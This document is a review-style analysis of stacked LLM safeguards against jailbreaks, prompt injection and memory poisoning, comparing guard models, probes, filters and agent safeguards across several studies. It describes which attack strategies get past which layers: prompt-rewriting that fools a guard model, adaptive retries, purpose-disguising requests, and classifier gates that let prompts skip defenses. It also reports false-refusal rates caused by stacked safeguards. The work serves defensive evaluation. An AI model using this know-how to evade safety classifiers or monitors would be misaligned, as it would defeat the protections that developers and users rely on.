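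Thresholds can also make probes block too many benign prompts. At a threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts, which cover similar topics to the harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem across four model families. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. A developer adding a probe to a stack would need to set its threshold on the service's own traffic, then test it separately against attacks.

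### The guard model against another attacker

The guard model seemed to be the only strong layer, but it had an advantage against the main attack, which changes only the sentences around the harmful request. The guard's input therefore always included the original request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tried a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt, including the request. It typically tested 24 candidates per behavior, compared with 720 for the sentence search. With fewer tries, it did much worse than the sentence search against most of the stack on Vicuna, but much better against the guard.

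| Layer attacked | Sentence search | Model rewriting the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Vote over copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The rewriting attack had a success rate of 0.19 against the guard, compared with 0.03 for the sentence search, and used a thirtieth of the search budget. Of the 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard only with the rewriting attack and 6 only with the sentence search. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the attacking model turned the request into something the guard classified as benign.

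They add that the guard was not useless, because 81% of the rewriting attempts still failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard's measured benefit against this attacker was only about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the attacker's success rate with the guard in place, 15% to 24%, includes the 22% rate without it. The comparison is rough because the searches were separate, but it gives no sign of the strong protection seen in the first test.

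By contrast, the refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the sentence search but was the strongest layer against the rewriting attack, cutting its success rate from 22% to 7%. An attacker with a larger budget might have overcome it. Still, a developer who had tested only with the sentence search would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt, which is the wrong choice against the rewriting attack.

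The main finding about pairs, that none stands out, also held under the rewriting attack. The baseline correlation was 0.296, and the fifteen pairs without the guard ranged from 0.033 to 0.326. Only one pair exceeded the baseline, by 0.030. Case difficulty accounted for 48% of the average correlation. The two attacks are very different and gave completely different results for which layer is strongest, but no pair stood out under either.

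A φ for two safeguards is hard to interpret without knowing which attack and target model were used. On Vicuna, with the same safeguards, the typical φ was about 0.6 for one attack and no more than 0.33 for the other.

### Older models and single messages

Both target models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The results may not carry over to a stack whose layers stop most attacks.

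The finding that no pair stands out is weak evidence about whether a strong probe and a strong classifier would complement each other, as they did in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The likelihood filter and the probes on Vicuna blocked almost nothing, so pairing them could not have shown such a benefit.

The experiment also covered only single-message attacks and left out prompt injection. In a long conversation, an attacker can learn from refusals and spread a request over many turns, which might help some layers and hurt others. Each attack used one of two fixed strategies, but a real attacker could try both and keep whichever worked. On Vicuna, such an attacker would get past the guard on about 21% of attempts, since 64 of the 300 succeeded with at least one strategy.

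### What changed between August and November

The August version, then titled *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, reported a more striking result, a positive φ for all fifteen pairs without the guard, from 0.30 to 0.75. It concluded that layers multiply protection only if they are independent, and that in practice they are not. Yang's October paper on agent gates cites that version for the positive correlations.

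The correlations are still positive in the revision, but the comparison has changed. The August experiment used a single random seed and compared each φ with zero, which is the right test of whether the layers are independent. The revision added repeated attacks on the undefended model to check for shared weaknesses, and these gave a baseline of 0.62. Thirteen of the fifteen August values are below that baseline, though this comparison is only approximate because the two sets of figures come from different setups.

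Some of the variation in correlation among the August pairs came from how the researchers set the thresholds. They used the same 100 benign prompts they later used to measure false refusals, so blocking 1% meant blocking a single prompt. The five lowest correlations, 0.30 to 0.39, all involved the token statistic, which appeared to be the most independent layer and the strongest after the guard. When the researchers set its threshold on outside text, the attack success rate against it rose from 35% to 64%. In the revision, where it blocks almost nothing, its correlations with the same five layers are between 0.53 and 0.63.

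In the August version, the researchers had already recognized that difficulty explained most of the correlation between unlike layers. Among behaviors of similar difficulty, only the two probes still clearly tended to fail together. The researchers had added that pair after they could not measure their original choice of similar layers with the first attack they tried. The result was also fragile. When they graded every answer five times, two pairs of unlike layers passed the same test for failing together, and with the outside thresholds they could not calculate the test for the probes. In that same version, they withdrew the claim that similar mechanisms caused the shared failures.

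The practical advice changed too. In August, Alotaibi, Ahmed and their two coauthors at the time recommended using φ to choose layers that do not duplicate each other, then testing the assembled stack. Yang endorses this procedure based on separate data. The November revision still recommends testing the assembled stack, but concludes that φ cannot identify near-duplicate layers with 100 behaviors and these attacks. It also finds that the six layers without the guard, once assembled, let through more than the separate tests predicted, whereas the August version found that they let through less.

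## Does the assembled stack perform as its parts predict?

The assembled stack often performs worse than its parts predict. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks, more attacks got through than separate tests of the layers had predicted, and the largest stacks refused more legitimate requests than their layers did separately. In tests on AI agents, safeguards that each left most ordinary tasks intact stopped nearly all of them when combined. Stacking has done better when most of the layers are good filters and the attacker does not adapt.

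### Attacks on whole stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted what a stack would let through by counting the behaviors on which the separate attacks had beaten every one of its layers. Unlike the independence prediction, this count allows for layers that fail on the same behaviors. They then ran the sentence search against the assembled stacks on Vicuna, making 300 attempts on each. In these tests, a single prompt had to get past every layer.

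| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle and early probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal priming | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and vote over copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Without the guard model, the other six layers together let through 57.3% of behaviors, compared with the 47.3% predicted from their separate tests. The best of the six, the vote over perturbed copies, let through 64.7% on its own. Adding the other five was therefore predicted to lower that rate by about 17 points, but lowered it by only about 7.

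None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. In each pair, adding the second layer would increase computation and false refusals without measurably improving protection against this attack.

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts and the guard model alone let through 9, a difference that is not statistically significant. With so few successful attacks, the test could not have detected a modest benefit from the other six layers. The test also used only the sentence search. The other layers might add more against the rewriting attack, which refusal priming resisted better than the guard did.

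On Llama-2, none of the 300 attempts got past the full stack. Without the guard, the stack let through 6.3% of behaviors, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that its best single layer let through.

### Why separate tests give a best case

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers. But for at least some of the pairs, chance in the search could explain the gap by itself.

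The attack on undefended Vicuna succeeded on 74% of behaviors, and repeated runs had a correlation of 0.62. The formula for the joint miss rate then gives the share of behaviors on which two such runs both succeed:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Applying the same prediction method to two attacks on a model with no safeguards would therefore give a success rate of 67%, although each attack succeeds 74% of the time. The prediction for the two probes was also 67%, and neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the searches against it produced. When the researchers attacked both probes together, the success rate was 75%, about the same as with no safeguards. The prediction had counted chance failures in either search as protection from the probes.

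Each layer adds a search that can fail by chance, so predicted attack success keeps falling even if the layers do nothing. Someone attacking the real stack needs only one search to succeed against all the layers. For the six-layer stack, the experiment cannot separate this effect from real interactions between the layers. It would help to count the behaviors on which six attacks on the undefended model all succeeded, but the researchers ran only three.

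Testing layers separately can also underestimate a stack, since there may be no single prompt that gets past every layer. This probably mattered little on Vicuna, where four of the seven layers blocked almost nothing. The best-case reading is therefore an empirical result for these stacks and this attack. Another stack could do better than its parts predict if getting past one layer makes it harder to get past another.

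### Stacks of filters that work on their own

Luo and Han (2026) got a much better result from stacking in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, partly on the same Vicuna model. They first checked how much each of 15 safeguards lowered the quality of ordinary answers, then tested 11 of them against five jailbreak methods chosen from 19. Each method had a fixed number of tries per harmful request, and a request counted as answered if any try succeeded.

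Used alone as output checks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard lowered attack success by 67% and 71%. Together they lowered it by 84%. If the guards failed independently, about 10% of successful attacks would remain (33% × 29%), but 16% did. The second guard clearly helped, though the comparison with independence is rough because these figures are averages over several attacks.

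The strongest recommended stack has two input filters, a safety reminder wrapped around the request and three output guards. It lowered attack success by 97.4%, compared with 79.9% for the best single safeguard, but the quality of answers to ordinary questions fell by 9.2% on the study's measure, and each answer took about two seconds longer. On two newer small models, the stack lowered attack success by 100% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 96% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). It refused about 8% of 250 benign prompts that neither model had refused without safeguards.

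The choice of attacks explains part of the difference between Luo and Han's results and Alotaibi and Ahmed's. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models and did not adapt them to the safeguards, and they acknowledge that their tests may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. Their layers were also stronger individually. Most of their filters stopped more than half of the attacks on their own, whereas most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers stopped almost none. Neither study used an adaptive attack on a stack with several strong layers.

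### Refusals that no layer produces alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran their stacks on the 100 benign prompts in JailbreakBench. Undefended Vicuna refused 8%. Neither the likelihood filter nor the token statistic raised that rate. With a single layer in place, the rate was 15% for the early probe, 20% for the vote, 26% for either the middle probe or the guard model, and 39% for refusal priming.

For 60% of the prompts, at least one layer refused when tested alone. If the layers had refused prompts independently, that figure would have been 81%, so they tended to refuse the same ones. The assembled stack still refused 83%. It refused every prompt that any layer had refused alone, plus 23 that none had.

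Another benchmark, OR-Bench, collects harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Based on separate tests of the safeguards, the stack was predicted to refuse 90% of 400 such prompts, but it refused all but two (99.5%). Vicuna refused 16% of them without safeguards and 86% with the priming prompt alone, so the stack would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

Filters such as the guard model only block or pass the user's prompt, so combining them blocks a prompt only if at least one filter would block it alone. Refusal priming and the vote over copies change how the target model generates its answer, so together they can produce a refusal that neither would produce alone. In the stack, the target receives several copies of the prompt with random typos, each under a system prompt that encourages refusal. It might answer the clean prompt despite the priming, and answer the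 copies with typos when there is no priming, but refuse most copies when both apply, so that the vote returns a refusal.

Alotaibi and Ahmed identify these two layers as the likely source of the extra refusals, but they did not test the pair on its own, so the explanation is unconfirmed. The guard model is not the main cause, because the stack still refused 82% of the JailbreakBench prompts without it. That six-layer stack refused most benign prompts and still let through more than half of the attacks.

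Layers that alter the prompt can also weaken another layer of the stack, the model's own trained refusals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 safeguards one at a time on six open models. A safety instruction called PriorityGoal reduced a DeepSeek model's acceptance of unsafe requests from 18.1% to 7.5%, but increased a Llama model's from 7.5% to 25.6%.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports a similar effect for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a filter based on Llama Guard raised the success rate of attacks hidden in the descriptions of the agent's tools. The paper suggests that the filter's system prompt may have interfered with the model's refusals.

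### Thirteen agent safeguards in 66 combinations

An agent depends even more on what its safeguards pass along, because each step of a task uses text from earlier steps. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 safeguards against prompt injection. Some mark or rewrite outside text, some restrict or check the agent's tool calls, and others clean the text that tools return.

The researchers built five stacks of four safeguards each, then tested every smaller combination that kept the same order. With the undefended agent, this made 66 versions. Each ran on the same tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each version had 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one. Averaging the published results by the number of safeguards gives this pattern:

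| Safeguards | Versions | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 13.3% |
| One | 13 | 72% | 8.2% |
| Two | 27 | 58% | 4.2% |
| Three | 20 | 43% | 3.0% |
| Four | 5 | 29% | 1.9% |

On average, going from two safeguards to four lowered attack success by about 2 points and task completion by 29 points. These averages mix different safeguards, and individual stacks varied widely.

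The most extreme case combined four safeguards. Spotlighting marks outside text, PromptArmor neutralizes suspicious text, TaskShield checks proposed tool calls against the user's task, and CommandSans removes text that looks like a command. The agent completed between 57.5% and 72.5% of ordinary tasks with one of these in place, but only 5% (2 of 40) with all four. If each safeguard had caused only the failures it caused alone, and no two had caused the same failure, the agent would still have completed 30%.

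No attack succeeded against this stack in the main test, but that may be because the agent did so little. In its 240 attacked runs, it never sent a message, changed a file or took any other action that alters outside data.

The drop to 5% depended on the model. With the same stack, the agent completed 47.5% of tasks on Qwen-Max, down from 77.5% without safeguards, and 50% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, down from 82.5%.

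A simpler pair did much better. Delimiters puts markers around text from outside sources, and ToolFilter limits the tools available for a task. Together they let through 0.4% of attacks, and the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks. ToolFilter alone let through 4.2% of attacks, and the agent completed 52.5% of tasks, so adding Delimiters improved both results. With the pair, the agent also used 40% fewer tokens than it did undefended. TaskShield and CommandSans together stopped every attack in the main test, but the agent took more than 15 minutes per ordinary task on average, compared with 15 seconds when undefended.

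The four-layer stack lost its advantage over the simpler pair when Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each complete stack. In 100 runs per stack, 8% of attacks succeeded against Delimiters with ToolFilter, compared with 18% when the same attacks were run without safeguards. The corresponding rates were 8% and 14% for the four-layer stack, and 11% and 44% for TaskShield with CommandSans. Each stack therefore still gave some protection.

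In a separate test, another language model revised its attack after seeing how earlier attempts had failed. Within five attempts per task, it got past each stack on one of eight or ten tasks. These samples are too small to rank the stacks, but they show that a stack can block every fixed attack and still be vulnerable to one that adapts.

### What one layer passes to the next

To find out why the four-layer stack had failed on 38 of its 40 ordinary tasks, three of the researchers compared its logs with those of its individual safeguards and smaller combinations. They attributed 30 failures (79%) to interactions. In 18 of these, the safeguards' combined restrictions stopped the task, though no safeguard had shown the failure alone. In the other 12, one safeguard had rewritten or removed information that a later one used. Only 6 failures matched a problem that a single safeguard had caused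 by itself, and 2 remained unclear. The most common symptom was a tool request in a format the agent's software could not read.

In one example from another stack, a user asked the agent to send a message containing the word "Congrats". A safeguard that paraphrases text to disrupt hidden instructions changed the word to "Congratulations", so the agent found the right recipient but failed the task, which required the exact wording. In another case, Spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID number. The agent passed the altered number to a tool, which reported that the file did not exist.

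The researchers repaired some of these handoffs without changing the safeguards' order or blocking rules. In the four-layer stack, they kept a record of each piece of text's source after a safeguard cleaned it. Task completion rose from 5% to 35%, and still none of the attacks in the fixed set succeeded. This is strong evidence that lost information caused many of the failures, although the repaired agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended one. Similar repairs to two other stacks raised completion by 7.5 and 2.5 percentage points and stopped the few attacks that had succeeded.

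Chen and colleagues turned their findings into 11 rules, such as keeping the user's original request and protecting file IDs from rewriting. They then had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, repair six pairs of safeguards that they had not used to develop the rules. The unrepaired pairs completed 67% of ordinary tasks. Repairs based only on the source code raised this to 85%, and repairs that also used the rules raised it to 100%. One pair had completed every task before Codex changed it. Its completion rate fell to 71% when Codex worked without the rules and stayed at 100% when Codex had them. No attack succeeded in the scored runs, though the test covered just eight tasks per pair.

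### Changing the order

The order of the layers can determine whether a task succeeds. In one office task, the user asked the agent to copy the title "Help me" into another file. CommandSans skips any text shorter than eight characters, and Spotlighting adds an eight-character marker to text. When Spotlighting ran first, the marker made the title long enough for CommandSans to check. CommandSans misclassified "Help" as an instruction and removed it, so the agent wrote only "me". With the order reversed, CommandSans skipped the title and the agent copied it correctly, including in three repeated runs.

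Reordering safeguards does not always help. When Chen and colleagues combined two safeguards that both remove suspicious text, the agent lost information it needed, whichever ran first.

Luo and Han found that order affects protection too. One of their safeguards wraps the request in a safety reminder, and another adds examples of refusals. Alone, the reminder lowered attack success by 18.1% and the examples lowered it by 12.1%. Together, they lowered it by 21.9% when the reminder was applied first and by 30.5% when the examples were applied first. Applying the examples first also reduced answer quality more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%. Testing one order therefore cannot establish how much the other protects or how much it reduces answer quality.

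### The cost of stacked memory safeguards

Stacking had a much smaller downside in a study of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later treats as fact. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of four safeguards when nobody is attacking. The first looks for known attack phrases in each message before the agent stores anything, the second checks whether the message came from the user, and the third uses a language model to judge whether the message is suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, uses a model to judge whether to trust each memory the agent retrieves for a question.

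Bhowmik ran the agent three times on five long conversations with 255 questions. The full stack used 4.5% more tokens than the undefended agent, which equals the 1.5% added by the suspicious-message check plus the 3.0% added by the reranker. It caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but the study could have missed a loss of one or two points.

Measured accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the full stack, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because blocking one message changes the memories the agent extracts from later messages. Even with a safeguard that blocked nothing, accuracy in one conversation differed from the undefended agent's by 9 points, so a difference of this size can arise without any real improvement.

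Accuracy also did not fully reflect the harm from withheld memories. The reranker alone withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and the full stack did so for 8.0%. An audit of 50 memories the reranker had dropped found a good reason to drop only 2. About half were relevant to the question, but losing them rarely changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But the agent with the reranker used a different language model to answer questions than the undefended agent did, and changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. When both agents used the same model, the reranker had no detectable effect on accuracy.

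These results show little about how memory safeguards interact when they block more, because the first two never blocked anything and the third blocked only 3 of the 750 messages in each run. Even so, Bhowmik had to fix a failure that appeared only in the stack. Nesting the safeguards inside one another in the software cut the reranker off from the stored memories, so it failed on every question.

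## Which stages do the work when layers are added or removed?

An ablation adds or removes one layer of the stack, repeats the attacks and compares the results. Any change shows how much protection the layer adds to the others, which may be very different from what it could provide alone.

Suppose an input filter and an output filter stop the same 90% of attacks. Removing either one leaves attack success at 10%, so each looks useless. But if researchers start with an undefended model and add the filters one at a time, the first one added seems to provide all the protection. To separate the overlap from each layer's own effect, they have to test every combination of layers, which means four versions of a two-layer stack and 64 of a six-layer one. Chen and colleagues did this for their agent safeguards, but studies of jailbreaks usually test only a few versions.

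An earlier layer can also leave nothing for a later one to catch. In an ablation of memory safeguards for agents, *MutMem* (2026) reports that planted text reached the agent's selected memories for 94 of 100 targets. A check on signed labels removed all of it. A later layer, designed to withhold suspicious memories from the model, therefore had none to withhold, so the test did not measure how well that layer works.

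Whether a layer helps or hurts can depend on the layer it is paired with. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a step that decodes disguised requests before a guard model reads them. With LlamaGuard-3 as the guard, removing the step lowered attack success from 78% to 58%, because decoding had turned code that this guard already blocked into prose that it often missed. With another guard, GuardReasoner-VL, removing the step raised attack success from 71% to 82%.

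### Input hardening and an output check

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, ran an ablation across the input and output stages. Their defense has two input layers. Spotlighting puts markers around the user's message and tells the target model to treat everything inside them as data. A self-reminder then repeats the model's safety obligations. At the output, the target model rereads its own answer without the conversation that produced it. If this check, called the critic, finds the answer harmful, the defense replaces it with a refusal.

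The targets were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the attacks covered 300 harmful behaviors from the HarmBench benchmark. In the fixed test, each behavior had one prepared prompt. In the adaptive test, a third model, Mistral-7B, wrote its own prompt, read the reply and revised, up to ten times. The researchers kept every answer that the critic blocked in the fixed test, so they could calculate what the two input layers would have let through without the critic.

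| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both input layers | 18.3% | not run | 6.0% | not run |
| Both input layers and critic | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the two input layers together did only two percentage points better than spotlighting alone, a difference of six behaviors out of 300 that chance could easily explain. Adding the critic then cut the number of successful attacks from 55 to 29. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that a second input layer adds little protection and that a check on the answer adds more.

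This conclusion concerns what to add to an existing input layer. Compared with the undefended model, the input layers lowered attack success by 15.7 points on each target. Adding the critic lowered it by a smaller amount, a further 8.6 points on Qwen and 2.0 on Llama. The critic might have stopped many of the same attacks by itself, but the researchers did not test it alone.

### What ten tries changed

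The full defense let through 45.0% of behaviors on Qwen after ten tries, more than four times the fixed result. On Llama it let through 11.7%, which is 4.7 points lower than the self-reminder alone, but the difference is not statistically significant. The critic depends on the target model's ability to recognize harm in its own answers, so its value has to be measured again for each target.

Most of the rise in attack success on Qwen came from repeated attempts, and reading the replies added little. In a test on 100 behaviors, the full defense failed on 11 against fixed prompts, 41 against an attacker who knew only that each attempt had failed, and 48 against an attacker who saw the replies. The difference between 41 and 48 was not significant.

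The rise is still smaller than it would be if every try had the same chance of success. At 9.7% per try, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed on 64% of behaviors, and at 4.0% the figure would be 34%. The measured rates are lower, as they would be if some cases were harder than others.

Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the two input layers, spotlighting and the self-reminder, fail together because both depend on the model obeying an added instruction. They cite the finding that 73% of the behaviors that got past spotlighting on Qwen after ten tries also got past the self-reminder. But the self-reminder failed on 60.3% of all behaviors, so an overlap of about 60% would be expected even if the two layers failed independently. The figures give a failure correlation (φ) of about 0.30.

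When the attack was repeated with a new seed, about a quarter of behaviors changed outcome, which implies a rough baseline φ of 0.4 to 0.5 between two attacks on the same system. The overlap between the input layers is no higher, so it does not show a weakness specific to the pair. Each defense was also attacked separately, so the overlap is in behaviors, not prompts. The argument about obeying instructions may be right, but the 73% doesn't establish it.

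### A gate that switched off the defense

The final design applies input defenses to every request because an earlier version, meant to spare benign users from them, failed. In that version, a classifier scored each prompt, and only flagged prompts went through the input defenses, which at that stage were paraphrasing and spotlighting. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. A cleared prompt was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

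Some of that gap may come from the prompts themselves, since the classifier and the target model may mistake the same requests for safe ones. But the gate made these shared errors much more harmful, because any prompt it missed also skipped the other layers. On Qwen, the gated design let through 26.3% of the fixed attacks, while applying spotlighting to everything let through 20.3%.

With the gate removed, benign requests also went through the hardening. On the XSTest benchmark, false refusals of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Refusals of 200 closely matched unsafe prompts rose by only 1.5 percentage points on each model, which could be due to chance.

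Bayoumi and colleagues attribute most of the false refusals to input hardening, because the critic caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. This is right for Llama, where the self-reminder alone raised the false-refusal rate to 22.8%. On Qwen, however, the undefended model already made 24 false refusals, so the full defense added 25, and the critic caused 16 of those. The critic added the most protection beyond spotlighting on Qwen, but it also caused most of the added false refusals there.

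### Filters tested on ready-made jailbreaks

Results are more encouraging when the filters are stronger and the attacks are fixed. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against ten jailbreak methods, using seven target models and 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a benign prompt on the same topic. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice because those studies attacked models without filters.

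PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta and one of their two most sensitive filters, doesn't support this, because it flagged every benign prompt as well as nearly all the attacks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is better evidence. It let through less than 10% of attack prompts in nearly every combination of method and target, and flagged 14% of benign prompts.

Five of the six filters checked the answer as well as the request, so their results also show what checking the answer adds. The table shows results for Llama Guard, which flagged 6% of benign prompts, against two automated attacks. AutoDAN searches for fluent jailbreak text, and TAP has a language model rewrite the prompt. Both attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time on these targets when they were undefended.

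| Attack and target | Missed in the request | Missed in the answer | Missed in both | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on Mistral | 33% | 19% | 13% | 6% |
| AutoDAN on Vicuna | 24% | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| TAP on Qwen | 17% | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| TAP on Mistral | 13% | 31% | 8% | 4% |

Checking the answer caught about 40% to 60% of the attacks that the request check had missed. Two to three times as many still got through as multiplying the two checks' miss rates would predict, which is unsurprising because both checks used the same guard model. These rates are harder to interpret for attacks that usually fail, because the answer is often a harmless refusal that an output filter should let through.

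Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, went a step further and put eight defenses together. They averaged the results over up to nine target models. The defense that helped most depended on the attack:

| Attack | No added defense | Best single defense | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, a search that starts from a handwritten template | 87% | 0% (PromptGuard) | 0% |
| GCG, an optimized suffix | 57% | 9% (perplexity filter) | 2% |
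| TAP | 65% | 35% (erase-and-check) | 19% |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | 63% | 41% (Llama Guard 3) | 36% |

PromptGuard alone stopped every LAA attack, so the other seven defenses added nothing. Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a prompt and examines what remains, was the best single defense against TAP, but using all eight defenses cut TAP's remaining success rate almost in half. Adding seven more defenses lowered DrAttack's success rate by five points. Chu and colleagues did not remove the defenses one at a time, so a developer cannot tell from these results which of the eight to keep.

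### Why fixed and adaptive tests disagree

Xin and colleagues conclude that studies that leave out filters overstate the danger of jailbreaks, while Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks make defenses look more protective than they are. Both can be right, since a filter may easily detect a jailbreak that works on an unfiltered model but still miss the next version of it.

The filter studies used jailbreaks developed against the target model alone. Two of the methods, PAIR and TAP, revise their prompts after a failure, but they use only the target's replies to do so, so the revisions aren't aimed at getting past a filter. Such tests can indicate how well filters stop users who copy known jailbreaks, but not how much effort someone would need to find a new one.

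The two kinds of study also examined different layers, mainly separate guard models in one case and instructions to the target in the other, so the attacks explain only part of the contrast. Bayoumi and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because the layers stayed the same while the attacks changed. It shows that testing on fixed prompts can lead developers to choose the wrong layer. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder were nearly tied on fixed prompts, so a developer with room for only one would have had no reason to choose the self-reminder. After ten tries, however, spotlighting let through almost twice as many behaviors.

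### Attacks aimed at four checkpoints

Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders switch layers off. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to infer which stage is weak from which attacks succeed. They describe a model's safety as four checkpoints, two on the request and two on the answer. In each pair, one looks for harmful words and the other judges the purpose.

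The 3,312 tests used 81 harmful requests rewritten with 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint. One technique changed letters to symbols to evade a check on the words of the request. Another asked how to detect a crime instead of how to commit it, to evade a check on the purpose of the answer. A grader scored each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

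| Checkpoint targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Words of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Words of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output-stage defenses are the weakest, but their study's design doesn't support this well. The prompts aimed at the output stage also give a legitimate-sounding purpose for the request, so they target input and output defenses at the same time. Asking for an unusual answer format added 25 points on GPT-5 but only 6 on the other two models, compared with prompts that only disguise the purpose. The study also never switched a safety check on or off, and the companies don't disclose which checks run behind their interfaces, so an attack labeled as evading an output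 filter may not have encountered one.

The results also depend on a grader that received the general category of harm but not the original request. It could therefore score advice on recognizing identity theft as a leak, even if the advice would not help a thief. The overall success rate was 52.7% on the weighted scale, but 22.6% when only full compliance counted. Claude Sonnet 4 was both a target and the grader, although its labels agreed with human labels on 91 of the 100 answers checked.

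The more secure finding is that changing letters to symbols or splitting up words worked slightly worse than asking plainly on all three models, while claiming a purpose such as crime prevention worked far better. Filters for disguised spelling would therefore add little to these models' own refusals.

### Matching controls to threats

Different layers may also protect against different threats. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four simple programs that imitate a chatbot service. One had no defenses. Another had a filter that refused requests containing known jailbreak phrases, and a third had budget controls, which limit answer length, choice of model and requests per second. The fourth had both, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removed passwords and personal data. An automated scanner sent 17 kinds of probe and counted the vulnerable responses.

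| Threat | No defense | Phrase filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The tools row is easy to explain, because only the full stack had a login. The budget column is misleading. Budget controls do not recognize jailbreaks, but the scanner sent probes fast enough to hit the limit of five requests per second, and the program rejected the ones that followed. Maiorano found the same problem in a second test with 60 prompts, where the budget controls seemed to block at least 98% until a delay between requests reduced that to zero.

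The phrase filter had earlier blocked every jailbreak prompt, but it blocked only 4 of 20 in the second test and 5 of 100 paraphrases of them. Putting the real model Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full stack blocked no additional prompts, but this is weak evidence that Gemini's safety training adds nothing. The test detected refusals by looking for the filter's stock phrase, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. Maiorano also did not test Gemini without the filter. The full stack included two controls that neither partial version had, so the experiment cannot measure how the filter and the budget controls interact.

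### Few ablations reach inside the model

Few published ablations compare activation or decoding layers with the other stages. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack included two probes, but the only layer they removed from the full stack was the guard model. Luo and Han list intervention during inference as a separate stage but concentrate on the three stages that are easiest to apply, and their strongest recommended stack works entirely on text.

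Research on internal defenses tends to compare versions of the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, describes a method that alters selected features of the model's activations during generation. Its ablation on Llama-3.1-8B varies how the method selects those features. This helps tune the layer, but it can't show whether the layer stops attacks that an input filter misses.

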